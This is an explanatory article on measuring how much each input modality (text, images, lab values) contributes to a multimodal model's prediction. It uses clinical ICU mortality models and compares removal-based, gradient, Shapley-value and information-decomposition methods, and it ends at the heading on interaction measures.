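# Attributing a multimodal model's predictions to its individual inputs

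## What does it mean for a modality to contribute to a prediction?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that combines several kinds of input, such as text, images and laboratory values, to make one prediction. Such models have many uses in medicine because a patient's record already contains numbers, text and images. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) presents one that predicts whether a patient will die in intensive care. It uses the first 48 hours of three inputs: a series of vital signs, laboratory values and other measurements; staff notes; and chest X-rays. The data came from 6,677 stays in MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. A second version predicts which of 25 diagnoses a patient has.

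Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of death. A doctor may want to know whether that prediction came from the blood results, a pessimistic sentence in a note, or a shadow on the X-ray. Attribution methods calculate a modality contribution, a number for how much one kind of input affected the output. But "contribute" has at least three meanings, and the number for the same model can differ depending on which one is used.

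### Where the inputs merge

*Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a modality as "a way in which a natural phenomenon is perceived or expressed". Modalities range from raw (close to the sensor) to abstract. An X-ray is fairly raw, while a radiologist's written description of it is more abstract. The notes in a hospital record may include that description, so two modalities can hold much the same content.

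A sub-network called an encoder first turns each modality's input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Hooman and colleagues used a Transformer (a network for sequences) for the measurements, a language model trained on clinical text for the notes, and an image network for the X-rays. Their model then converts all three embeddings to the same length, 256 numbers, so that later layers can combine them. This combining is called fusion, and it can happen at different stages.

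Early fusion combines the inputs before any of them passes through its own encoder. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a study of Swedish cancer patients, averaged laboratory and medication series over time, put the averages in one table with fixed facts about each patient, and trained ordinary classifiers on it. The study left out free text because it did not fit in the table. The columns keep their labels, but the classifier can combine them from its first operation.

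Intermediate fusion, also called joint fusion, combines embeddings partway through the network. *MILES* (2025), a paper on training such networks, describes it as the most common setting. The modalities are separable until their embeddings are combined. After that, any value inside the network may depend on all of them. The intensive-care model uses intermediate fusion, but it keeps ten separate pathways for single modalities and their combinations. It weights these pathways with routing coefficients that it computes for each patient.

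Late fusion trains a complete model for each modality and combines only their predictions. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, did this with vital signs and notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same database. Their final step is a sum:

log-odds of death = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two models' predictions on a standardised log-odds scale, w₁ and w₂ are learned weights, and b is a constant. The term w₁z₁ is exactly what the vital signs added to this patient's score. However, a sum of this kind cannot represent cases where a note changes the meaning of a blood pressure reading. Zero on the standardised scale is an average prediction, so w₁z₁ measures how far the patient's vital signs depart from the average, not how the score would change if nobody had measured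 them.

### Dependence, accuracy and information

*Dependence* is how much the model's output changes when one modality changes and the others stay fixed. It describes only the model, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the patient's outcome.

*Added accuracy* is how much better the predictions match the true outcomes with the modality than without it. Calculating it requires those outcomes (the labels), a measure of accuracy, and a choice of what to add the modality to.

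*Information* is how much a modality's data reveal about the label beyond what the other modalities reveal. It is a property of the data and does not depend on the model.

The intensive-care model shows how these differ. Hooman and colleagues trained it on patients with all three inputs, then switched inputs off at test time without retraining. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

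| Inputs left on | AUROC for death |
|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.76 |
| Notes | 0.71 |
| X-ray | 0.65 |
| Measurements and notes | 0.74 |
| Measurements and X-ray | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The X-ray alone scores 0.65, so the images carry some information about who dies. Adding it to the measurements and notes raises the score from 0.74 to 0.80, but adding it to the measurements alone lowers the score from 0.76 to 0.70. The X-ray therefore changes the score by +0.06 or −0.06, depending on whether the notes are present.

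The loss must come from this particular model, which was trained only on patients with notes, and not from the data. Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* that adding a modality never lowers the best attainable balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients with and without the outcome), because a decision rule can ignore the extra input. The same reasoning applies to AUROC.

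*VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models that read images together with tables, found the same split when models predicted respiratory rate. For five models, removing one modality or the other reduced the error. But removing both raised the average error to 19.2, compared with roughly 9 for most of the models with both inputs, so each modality carried useful information but the models combined the two badly.

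A modality can also provide information about the outcome without improving accuracy, even for a perfect model. Suppose the blood results put a patient's risk of death at 10%, and the X-ray would move it to 5% or to 20%. If the model flags only patients above 50%, no decision changes. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, in general, a new modality reduces the lowest attainable error rate for yes-or-no predictions only if it moves some patients across the cutoff. It may still improve the ranking of patients, so AUROC can increase even when the error rate stays the same.

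How much a model depends on a modality can also differ from how much that modality improves its accuracy. For essential hypertension, the intensive-care model's F1 score (which combines how many flagged patients have the condition with how many patients with the condition the model flags) is 0.61 with all modalities, and it stays at 0.61 when either the X-rays or the notes are removed. Hooman and colleagues take this to mean that the prediction relies mainly on the measurements. That may be right, but the score would also stay the same if removing the notes changed many individual predictions, half for the better and half for the worse. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested how language models use the separate fields of a record. In one condition, the models' accuracy differed by about two percentage points while their reliance on one field differed by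 16.7. In *Merit* (2026), which decodes a listener's attention, adding behavioural signals to an EEG recording of the brain raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.82 but lowered the credit due to the EEG from 0.40 to 0.22.

Stroke and related diseases are the hardest case to interpret. The F1 score falls from 0.61 to 0.12 without the notes but barely changes without the X-ray, so the model plainly depends on the notes. Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut, meaning a pattern that happens to track the label without reflecting the illness. But the drop in score is also consistent with the notes containing the legitimate evidence, since neither a blood test nor a chest X-ray shows the brain.

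The accuracy a modality appears to add depends on the strength of the comparison model and on the measure used. In *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, Feng (2026) audited 177 clinical studies that compared a multimodal model with a single-source one. The median gain in AUROC was 0.127 where the single-source model scored 0.70 or less, and 0.023 where it scored above 0.90. In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction*, Lu and Nemati (2026) compared an established model that uses only the patient record with a new one that also uses chest X-rays. The new model raised AUROC from 0.752 to 0.860 but caught 39% of the patients who needed ventilation, down from 74%. Only 14 of the 247 encounters ended in ventilation, and the part of the new model that uses the record had also been retrained, so the X-rays may not account for all of the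 difference.

### One patient or many

A modality's local contribution is its contribution to a single prediction, and its global contribution summarises many of these, usually as an average. In the late-fusion model of Bakumenko and colleagues, the notes had a median share of about 0.37 of the total contribution to the final score, and the vital signs supplied the rest. The notes' share was between 0.25 and 0.45 for roughly half the patients, and far outside that range for some.

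The average is least useful when the two single-modality models disagree, which is when a doctor would most want help. In 16% of cases, one model predicted high risk and the other low. Of these patients, 28% died, compared with 4% of those for whom both models predicted low risk. A typical share of 0.37 doesn't show which input indicated high risk for a particular patient. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If the X-ray raises the predicted risk by ten points for half the patients and lowers it by ten for the rest, its mean effect is zero.

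A modality's contribution measured over a whole dataset also applies only to the label being predicted. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (2026) reports that in MIMIC-III, demographic data are sufficient for predicting death, while the series of clinical measurements is essential for predicting respiratory diagnoses.

### Faithful or merely convincing

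Any of these numbers can misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because the reader will act on it.

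In the intensive-care model, for example, removing the notes lowers the F1 score for pneumonia from 0.52 to 0.42, and removing the chest X-ray lowers it to 0.45. The notes therefore matter at least as much as the X-ray, although most people would readily accept an explanation that mentioned only the X-ray.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot test its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with an explanation does not test its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. They apply the same standard to models that their designers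 call interpretable by construction, which is relevant to architectures with readable weights. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and argue for assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

### Missing and corrupted inputs

Many patients lack one of the inputs, and the reason it is missing affects what a contribution means. Statisticians classify these reasons using a scheme that *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976).

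- **Missing completely at random.** The gap has nothing to do with the patient. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.
- **Missing at random.** The gap is systematic, but other recorded facts explain it fully. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, describe blood pressure readings that are absent more often for young people without heart disease. Among people of the same age and heart health, those with and without a reading have similar blood pressure.
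- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** The gap depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. Digitale and colleagues' example is a lactate test that a clinician does not order because she expects a normal result. When a model runs, the outcome is unrecorded too, so a gap that depends on the outcome in ways the record does not explain also belongs here, and the absence of a test may then help to predict the label.

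Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that researchers cannot determine from a dataset alone whether its values are missing at random, because the test would require the missing values. The assumption has to come from knowledge of how the clinic works.

Hooman and colleagues used only patients who had all three inputs and then deleted one input from everybody. The deletion didn't depend on anything about the patient, so the results give little information about people who had no X-ray because nobody suspected a lung problem. Few studies do even this simple check. Feng found that 4% of the older studies in the audit, and an estimated 7% of the recent ones, tested the trained model with a whole modality absent.

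A corrupted input, such as a blurred image or an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name, is a different problem from a missing one. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) deliberately corrupts one of text, video and audio while leaving the other two clean. A system can usually detect that an X-ray is missing and substitute something like an average value, but a wrong X-ray looks like any other. Chowdhury and colleagues consider a simple case in which a fraction α of records contains material unrelated to the outcome. They calculate that balanced accuracy then cannot exceed 1 − α/2, however good the model, so the limit is 0.85 when 30% of records are replaced.

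### What the person using the model needs to know

A doctor who learns that the X-ray belongs to another patient needs to know how much *this* prediction depended on it. A hospital deciding whether to pay for more X-rays needs to know how much accuracy they add over the best model it could run without them. A developer choosing between improving the model and improving the data needs to know how much information the current data contain. The answer that one of them needs can mislead the other two.

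Moayedikia (2026) points out in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* that a model may stay just as confident when a modality is missing. The person relying on it then cannot tell whether a prediction used full or partial information.

Showing people what a system concludes from each modality can make them less likely to catch its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that used photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusion from each modality. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed correct advice more often than the others (80% against 71%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25% against 38%). When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. The system was right 75% of the time whether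 or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. The participants were not professional car buyers or doctors, and they saw separate conclusions, not modality contributions. No comparable trial has yet shown modality contributions to clinicians.

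## What is learned by removing a modality?

The most direct way to measure a modality's contribution is to remove it and see what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods work this way. They differ in how they remove an input, which model behavior they measure, and how they turn the measurements into one number per input.

Most trained models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a modality usually means replacing it with a substitute, such as a blank image or an average blood result. Because the model itself stays the same, the result describes how this particular model uses the modality. *Lluna* (2026), a paper on predicting with missing modalities, distinguishes this from the effect of retraining the model without the modality.

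### Leave-one-out removal

Leave-one-out removal compares the complete model with the same model minus one modality:

leave-one-out score of modality i = v(all modalities) − v(all except i)

Here v is whatever the researcher chooses to measure. The score is a change in output if v is the predicted risk for one patient, and a change in accuracy if v is AUROC over many patients. The 0.06 of AUROC that the intensive-care model lost without its X-rays is a leave-one-out score of the second kind.

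*Loud or Silent?* (2026) applied the method to a clinical model that reads an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), an ECG and simulated laboratory values. On 225 test cases, removing the echocardiogram raised the average error by 3.8, compared with 0.9 for the ECG and 0.7 for the laboratory values. The ECG and the laboratory values partly duplicate each other, which is part of the reason that removing either one raises the error so little.

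The method is less informative when there are only two modalities. Removing the text leaves just the image, so the text's score depends only on how well the model does with the image.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one small part of the input at a time. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, used it on three medical datasets. They divided each image into patches and each report into words, then hid each part in turn, reran the model, and recorded the absolute change in its outputs. For each modality, they added up the changes, averaged over patients, and divided by the total for all modalities. The resulting share, between 0 and 1, measures change in output, not accuracy.

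For chest X-rays with written reports, the image's share ranged from 0.02 to 0.59 across four models. The model with the highest share had a mean AUROC of 0.892 over 14 diagnostic labels, while a text-only model scored 0.921 and an image-only model 0.677. So the images had a large effect on the combined model's output, even though it scored lower than the text-only model.

The share also depends on how finely the researcher divides the input, because the method adds up one change per part. Gapp and colleagues got an image share of 0.59 when they divided the image into 196 patches and the text into single words. When they divided each modality into 16 parts, the same model's image share was 0.24, and the text had the larger share instead. They recommend the 16-part setting for this model, although their main results use the finer one.

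### Permutation across examples

Another option is to replace a modality with the same modality from a different example. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) did this with models that answer questions about images. They kept the question, swapped in a random image from the test set, and checked whether the answer was still correct. The perceptual score is the resulting fall in accuracy over the test set.

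One of the models Gat and colleagues tested, LXMERT, answered 68.97% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.46% with swapped images and 27.41% with swapped questions, so the raw scores were 32.51 points for the image and 41.56 for the question. They divide these scores by the model's own accuracy to compare models on one task. To compare tasks, they divide by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The image score is negative if the model does better with the wrong image than with the right one.

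The score can expose a flawed dataset. In SocialIQ, a model sees a video, a question and a proposed answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. The two models that Gat and colleagues tested lost only one to three points when the videos were swapped. They then trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone, and it scored 68.65%, higher than the original model's 64.84% with all the inputs. Correct answers tended to be cheerful and wrong ones gloomy, and an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier scored 66.7% without any training on the dataset.

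Each swapped-in image is realistic, but it no longer matches the question, and the training data may contain no such pairs.

### Gradients

Gradient methods can estimate the effect of removing something without actually removing it. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by that number estimates how much the output would change if the number were set to zero, assuming the output changes linearly with it.

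Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, calculated these products for every number in each modality's embedding. They used embeddings because pixel values and word codes are on different scales. They then combined each modality's products into one value, the square root of the sum of their squares, and converted these values to shares. The shares measure the output's sensitivity to each modality, not accuracy.

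In a model that classifies video clips by their sound, audio had 74% of the attribution and video 26%. Yerramilli and colleagues then added a training penalty that pushed the shares to 50/50, and accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 42.01%. This could mean that the model can use the two modalities in very different proportions and do equally well, or that the penalty changed the gradients without much changing what the model uses.

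There is some evidence that gradient-based attribution can favor the wrong modality. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, trained one classifier to identify a digit in an image and another to identify a number in the accompanying text. Gradient times input gave the image 84% of the credit for the image classifier and 77% for the text classifier. The test did not include the version of the method that works with embeddings.

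### Shapley values

Suppose a model's output is 0.30 with no input, 0.70 with text alone, 0.60 with an image alone, and 0.80 with both. The two inputs together raise the output by 0.50. The leave-one-out score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for the text and 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 for the image. These add up to only 0.30, because either input alone can produce part of the rise, and removing just one input does not undo that part.

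Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game, avoid this shortfall. They average a modality's effect over every order in which the modalities could arrive:

| Order of arrival | Text adds | Image adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Image, then text | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
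| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values, 0.30 and 0.20, add up to 0.50. The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S ⊆ N∖{i}

- N is the set of all modalities, and n is how many there are.
- i is the modality whose contribution φᵢ the formula gives.
- S is any set of the other modalities, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of modalities in it.
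- v(S) is the output, or the accuracy, when the model receives the modalities in S and substitutes for the rest. v(∅), the value with no real input, is the reference.
- S ∪ {i} is the set S with modality i added.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two modalities, it is always ½. With three, it is ⅓ when S is empty or has two members, and ⅙ when S has one member.

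*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) lists four properties that together hold only for Shapley values. The values add up to the total change from the reference. Two modalities with the same effect in every combination get the same credit. A modality that adds the same amount to every combination gets that amount, so one that never changes anything gets zero. If v is the sum of two measures, each modality's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two measures, which allows averaging over patients. These properties do not settle whether an even split is the right way to treat overlapping or interacting modalities.

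Whether a Shapley value measures output or accuracy depends on v. In multimodal research, v is usually a measure of predictive performance, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026). *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) calculated both kinds of Shapley value. Both kinds ranked MRI scans first in a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, and behaviour and environment first in one on adolescents, but the percentages differed. Some of that difference may be because the two kinds came from different types of model.

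Hu and colleagues calculate SHAPE scores by treating whole modalities as players, finding their Shapley values for the model's accuracy, and dividing those values by that accuracy. When models judged the sentiment of tweets with pictures, the text scored about 65 and the picture between 0 and 0.5 with all four types of fusion. In another task, the model had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Hu and colleagues treated the two sentences as separate modalities. With early fusion, the premise scored 21 and the hypothesis 38, and the model's accuracy was 82%. With late fusion, the scores were 6 and 46, and the accuracy was 70%.

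### How many runs does it take?

Exact Shapley values require v(S) for every possible set of players, and n players form 2ⁿ sets. For one patient, that means running the model 8 times with 3 players and 64 times with 6. With 100 players, it means about 1.27 × 10³⁰ runs, which would take about 40 quadrillion years at a million runs per second. Computing exact values therefore takes little computation when the players are whole modalities, but is infeasible when they are the individual words and patches of a long input.

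Sampling makes the larger problem manageable. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and video, draws random orders of the players. For each order, it starts from the reference, adds the players one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. Each player's estimate is the average change it causes over the sampled orders. With 100 players, 50 random orders take about 5,000 runs. The estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average) and approach the exact values as the number of orders grows.

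### MM-SHAP step by step

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, designed a Shapley-based score for models that process images and text. They made it independent of accuracy for two reasons. First, a model may use the image and still answer wrongly. Removing the image can't make the answer more wrong, so an accuracy-based score is zero. Second, accuracy fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a photo. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photo of a dog will probably also reject it for a blank or random photo. Its accuracy doesn't change, so the photo appears not to matter.

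MM-SHAP works as follows:

1. Divide the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the image into square patches. Each token and each patch is a player.
2. Choose the patch size so that there are roughly as many patches as text tokens. Most of the examples had 16 patches.
3. Hide some of the players and run the model. A special mask token replaces each hidden text token, and zeros replace the pixels of each hidden patch.
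4. Repeat this for 2p + 1 sampled combinations, where p is the number of players. A typical caption and photo have about 40 players between them, so this takes 81 runs instead of about a trillion.
5. Estimate a Shapley value for each player from the changes in output.
6. Drop the minus signs and add up the values for each modality.
7. Divide the text's total by the total for both modalities. The result is the text share, and the image has the rest.

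Suppose two text tokens have Shapley values of +0.20 and −0.10, and two image patches have +0.15 and +0.05. The absolute values sum to 0.30 for the text and 0.20 for the image, so the text share is 60%.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models: LXMERT, CLIP, and four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned (trained further) for a different purpose. The four tasks were matching captions to photos, two sets of questions about images (VQA and GQA), and VALSE, a harder matching test in which the wrong caption differs from the right one by a single phrase. The table gives the average text share in percent, using correct captions for the two matching tasks.

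| Model | Matching captions | VQA | GQA | VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 51.5 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| CLIP | 50.3 | – | – | 50.7 |
| ALBEF, photo search (MSCOCO) | 63.4 | – | – | 60.9 |
| ALBEF, photo search (Flickr30k) | 61.1 | – | – | 60.6 |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.6 | – | – | 56.0 |
| ALBEF, answering questions | 64.1 | 66.7 | – | 62.4 |

On VALSE, CLIP was balanced on average, LXMERT relied more on the image, and ALBEF relied more on the text. In earlier studies, all the models tested had relied more on the same modality. The text's share typically differed by about 12 percentage points from one example to another. It also depended on whether the caption matched the image. For LXMERT, it rose from 35.5% to 62.8% when the caption came from a different photo.

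The text share had almost nothing to do with accuracy. LXMERT ranked the right caption higher 69.2% of the time on one set of VALSE counting problems and 42.6% on another, but its text share was nearly the same on both (47.3% and 46.4%). The question-answering version of ALBEF rejected every correct caption in VALSE, yet its text share was 62.4%.

Parcalabescu and Frank say their results for LXMERT contradict those of Gat and colleagues, who found that it relied more on text. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Parcalabescu and Frank cite the 41.9% text share from VALSE, while Gat and colleagues tested question answering. For question answering, MM-SHAP gives a text share of 51.5%, and the perceptual scores of 41.56 for text and 32.51 for images convert to a text share of 56%.

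### When one modality has far more parts

Parcalabescu and Frank could match the number of patches to the number of tokens because an image can be cut into any number of pieces, but matching them is harder with video. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) treated each frame and each word as a player and sampled 5,000 combinations. They reported one share based on the sum of absolute values for each modality, as in MM-SHAP, and another based on the average per frame or word.

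The two shares can rank models in opposite orders. On EgoSchema, a set of multiple-choice questions about first-person videos, VideoLLaMA3 read up to 180 frames, and the video's share was 0.30 by the sum and 0.14 by the average. FrozenBiLM, an older model, read 10 frames, and the video's share was 0.09 by the sum and 0.31 by the average. VideoLLaMA3 therefore relied on video more than FrozenBiLM did by the sum, but less by the average.

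For VideoLLaMA3, hiding whole modalities supports using the sum over the average. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points without the video and by 6 without the question, though the 6-point drop is only three answers out of 50. The sum also ranked the video (0.30) above the question (0.14), whereas the average ranked the question (0.40) well above the video (0.14). FrozenBiLM's accuracy was 20%, the same as guessing, so hiding its inputs could show little.

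Having many parts also makes sampling errors more serious. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these errors average out over a dataset, but that is true only of signed values, not absolute ones. If a patch has no effect, its estimates will be slightly positive in some samples and slightly negative in others, so their absolute values will average above zero. This can inflate the share of a modality with many unimportant parts.

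Hasić and colleagues included MM-SHAP in their test with digits and text. For the classifier that had learned to identify the digit in the image, MM-SHAP ranked the image first in only 28% of cases and gave the text 55% of the credit on average. For the text classifier, it ranked the text first in 97% of cases. InterSHAP, a Shapley-based method that separates each modality's own effect from their interaction, was right every time for both classifiers.

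### What absolute values hide

In the example with a text share of 60%, the text tokens had values of +0.20 and −0.10, a net effect of +0.10, and the patches had a net effect of +0.20. The image therefore raised the output twice as much as the text did. The text still had the larger share because the share is calculated from absolute values, which add up to 0.30 for the two text tokens even though their effects partly cancelled out.

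The shares also omit the direction of each effect. Suppose the notes raise a patient's predicted risk of death by 0.40 and the X-ray lowers it by 0.10. The shares are 80% and 20%, the same as if the X-ray had raised the risk by 0.10. A doctor would want to know that the X-ray lowered the predicted risk.

Even a signed contribution to the output does not show whether the modality helped. If the notes raised the predicted risk, they moved the prediction in the right direction only if the patient died. Judging whether they helped therefore requires the true outcome, which MM-SHAP deliberately leaves out. *Lluna* uses signed values for how useful each modality was. In one task, subtitles had a mean contribution of −0.007 nats (a unit of log-probability), so on average they did slightly more harm than good, even though they interacted positively with both the sound and the picture. An absolute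 share would not distinguish that harm from a helpful contribution.

### The substitute and the reference

All of these methods except gradients require an explicit choice of what replaces the removed input. MM-SHAP replaces image patches with zeros, which makes them black, and a black patch can look like a feature of the image. Gapp and colleagues reduce this problem by using the average brightness of the same image. Swapping in another patient's X-ray gives a realistic image, but that image may contain evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

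The results for one of Hu and colleagues' sentiment datasets show how much this matters. An early-fusion model that used speech and its transcript was right 80.2% of the time, but always answering "positive" would have been right 71.0%. SHAPE uses the lower figure as its reference, so there were only about nine percentage points of accuracy to divide. The transcript received nearly all of them, for a SHAPE score of 11.5. Its perceptual score in the same model was almost twice as high, at 21.8, because swapping transcripts misled the model and reduced its accuracy to about 63%, lower than always answering "positive".

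The reference can change the contributions even if everything else stays the same. In the example with outputs of 0.70 for text, 0.60 for the image and 0.80 for both, the reference was 0.30:

| Reference | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With two modalities, raising the reference lowers both Shapley values by half as much. The image's share of the total change can fall from 40% to zero, and its Shapley value can then become negative, even though the model's response to the real inputs is the same in every row. In practice, a new substitute usually also changes the outputs for text alone and image alone.

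Even an "average" reference can mean two things. A researcher can give the model an input in which every value is average, or run the model on many real patients and average the outputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 when lactate is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, 20% of patients are above the cutoff, and the mean lactate is below it. The first method gives a reference output of 0, and the second gives 0.20. Lactate's contribution for a patient above the cutoff is then 1.00 using the first reference and 0.80 using the second. For a patient below the cutoff, it is 0 using the first and −0.20 using the second.

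Hasić and colleagues use a slightly edited image and text as the reference, chosen so that the model's decision changes. They then measure how far restoring each original modality moves the output back. The resulting contributions explain why the model predicted one diagnosis over a nearby alternative, whereas contributions measured from the average output explain how a patient's risk came to differ from a typical patient's.

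## How is credit divided when modalities overlap or interact?

Two modalities can overlap, so that either one alone is as useful as both together, or interact, so that neither helps without the other. Two small tasks show how attribution methods handle these cases. In both tasks, the answer is equally often 0 or 1, and each modality contains a single 0 or 1.

In the duplicate task, each modality contains the answer. In the exclusive-or task, the answer is 1 if the two modalities differ and 0 if they match, so given only one modality, either answer is equally likely. The table shows a perfect model's accuracy with each set of inputs, and the resulting scores.

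| Task | Neither | Text only | Image only | Both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the duplicate task, the first modality added contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing. In the exclusive-or task, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each modality gets 0.25 in both tasks. Yet a hospital could drop either modality from the duplicate task's model without hurting its predictions, while dropping either one in the exclusive-or task would leave the model no better than chance.

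Leave-one-out scores do differ between the two tasks, but they have other problems. Two useless modalities would also score 0 each, and the two scores of 0.5 in the exclusive-or task add up to twice the real gain. One score per modality gives only two numbers, which is too few to describe the three gains (from the text, from the image, and from both together).

### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

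Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, uses four numbers for two modalities. It measures information in bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Learning the result of a fair coin toss supplies 1 bit. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of the field, give the equations for modalities X₁ and X₂ and an answer Y:

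I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

- R is redundancy, the information that either modality supplies.
- U₁ and U₂ are uniqueness, the information that only X₁ or only X₂ supplies.
- S is synergy, the information that appears only when both are read together.

The decomposition completely separates the duplicate task from the exclusive-or task. In the duplicate task, each modality alone supplies 1 bit, and the two together also supply 1 bit. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S = 0. Neither part can be negative, so both are 0. The same argument gives U₁ = 0, which leaves R = 1. In the exclusive-or task, each modality alone supplies 0 bits, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0 and S = 1.

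### Why the equations are not enough

These two tasks are extreme cases, and the three equations usually cannot determine the four unknowns. Suppose the answer is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the inputs are independent coin tosses. Each input alone supplies 0.31 bits, and both together supply 0.81. If R is 0, each modality has 0.31 bits of unique information and S is 0.19. If R is 0.31, neither has any unique information and S is 0.50. Both solutions satisfy the equations, as does any solution with R between those values.

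A further definition is needed to settle the matter. For each possible answer, Williams and Beer calculate how much information each modality supplies about that answer and take the smaller amount. They define R as the average of these smaller amounts over the answers.

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different definition in 2014. They consider every imaginary dataset in which each modality, taken separately, has the same relationship to the answer as in the real data. Only the way the two modalities go together may change. They then find the imaginary dataset Q in which the two modalities jointly supply the least information, and define synergy as the difference:

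S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y)

For the task where both inputs must be 1, there is an imaginary dataset in which the two inputs are always equal. Each input keeps its original relationship to the answer, but the second adds nothing to the first, so the total information about the answer falls from 0.81 bits to 0.31. Synergy is therefore 0.50 bits, redundancy is 0.31, and uniqueness is 0. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to check an estimator and describes the task as containing some unique information, although it contains none under the definition the paper adopts.

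The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose the answer is a pair of independent coin tosses, and each modality records a different one. Williams and Beer's definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the modalities share no information. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives 1 bit unique to each modality and no redundancy or synergy, which is closer to what most people would mean by "unique" and "redundant".

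### Estimating the four parts

Liang and colleagues brought the decomposition into mainstream multimodal research in 2023, using Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. They offered two ways to find the minimum. CVX sorts each modality's features into a limited number of groups and solves the minimisation directly. BATCH is for long lists of continuous numbers, such as embeddings. It works on batches of examples:

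1. Two small networks score how well each pairing of an X₁ with an X₂ fits each possible answer.
2. An algorithm rescales the rows and columns of these scores until each modality's relationship to the answer matches the data.
3. Training adjusts the networks to make the joint information as small as possible.
4. The four parts follow from this minimum and the three measured quantities in the equations.

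If training stops short of the true minimum, the estimates of synergy and redundancy are too low, and the estimates of both unique parts are too high.

### Interaction measures

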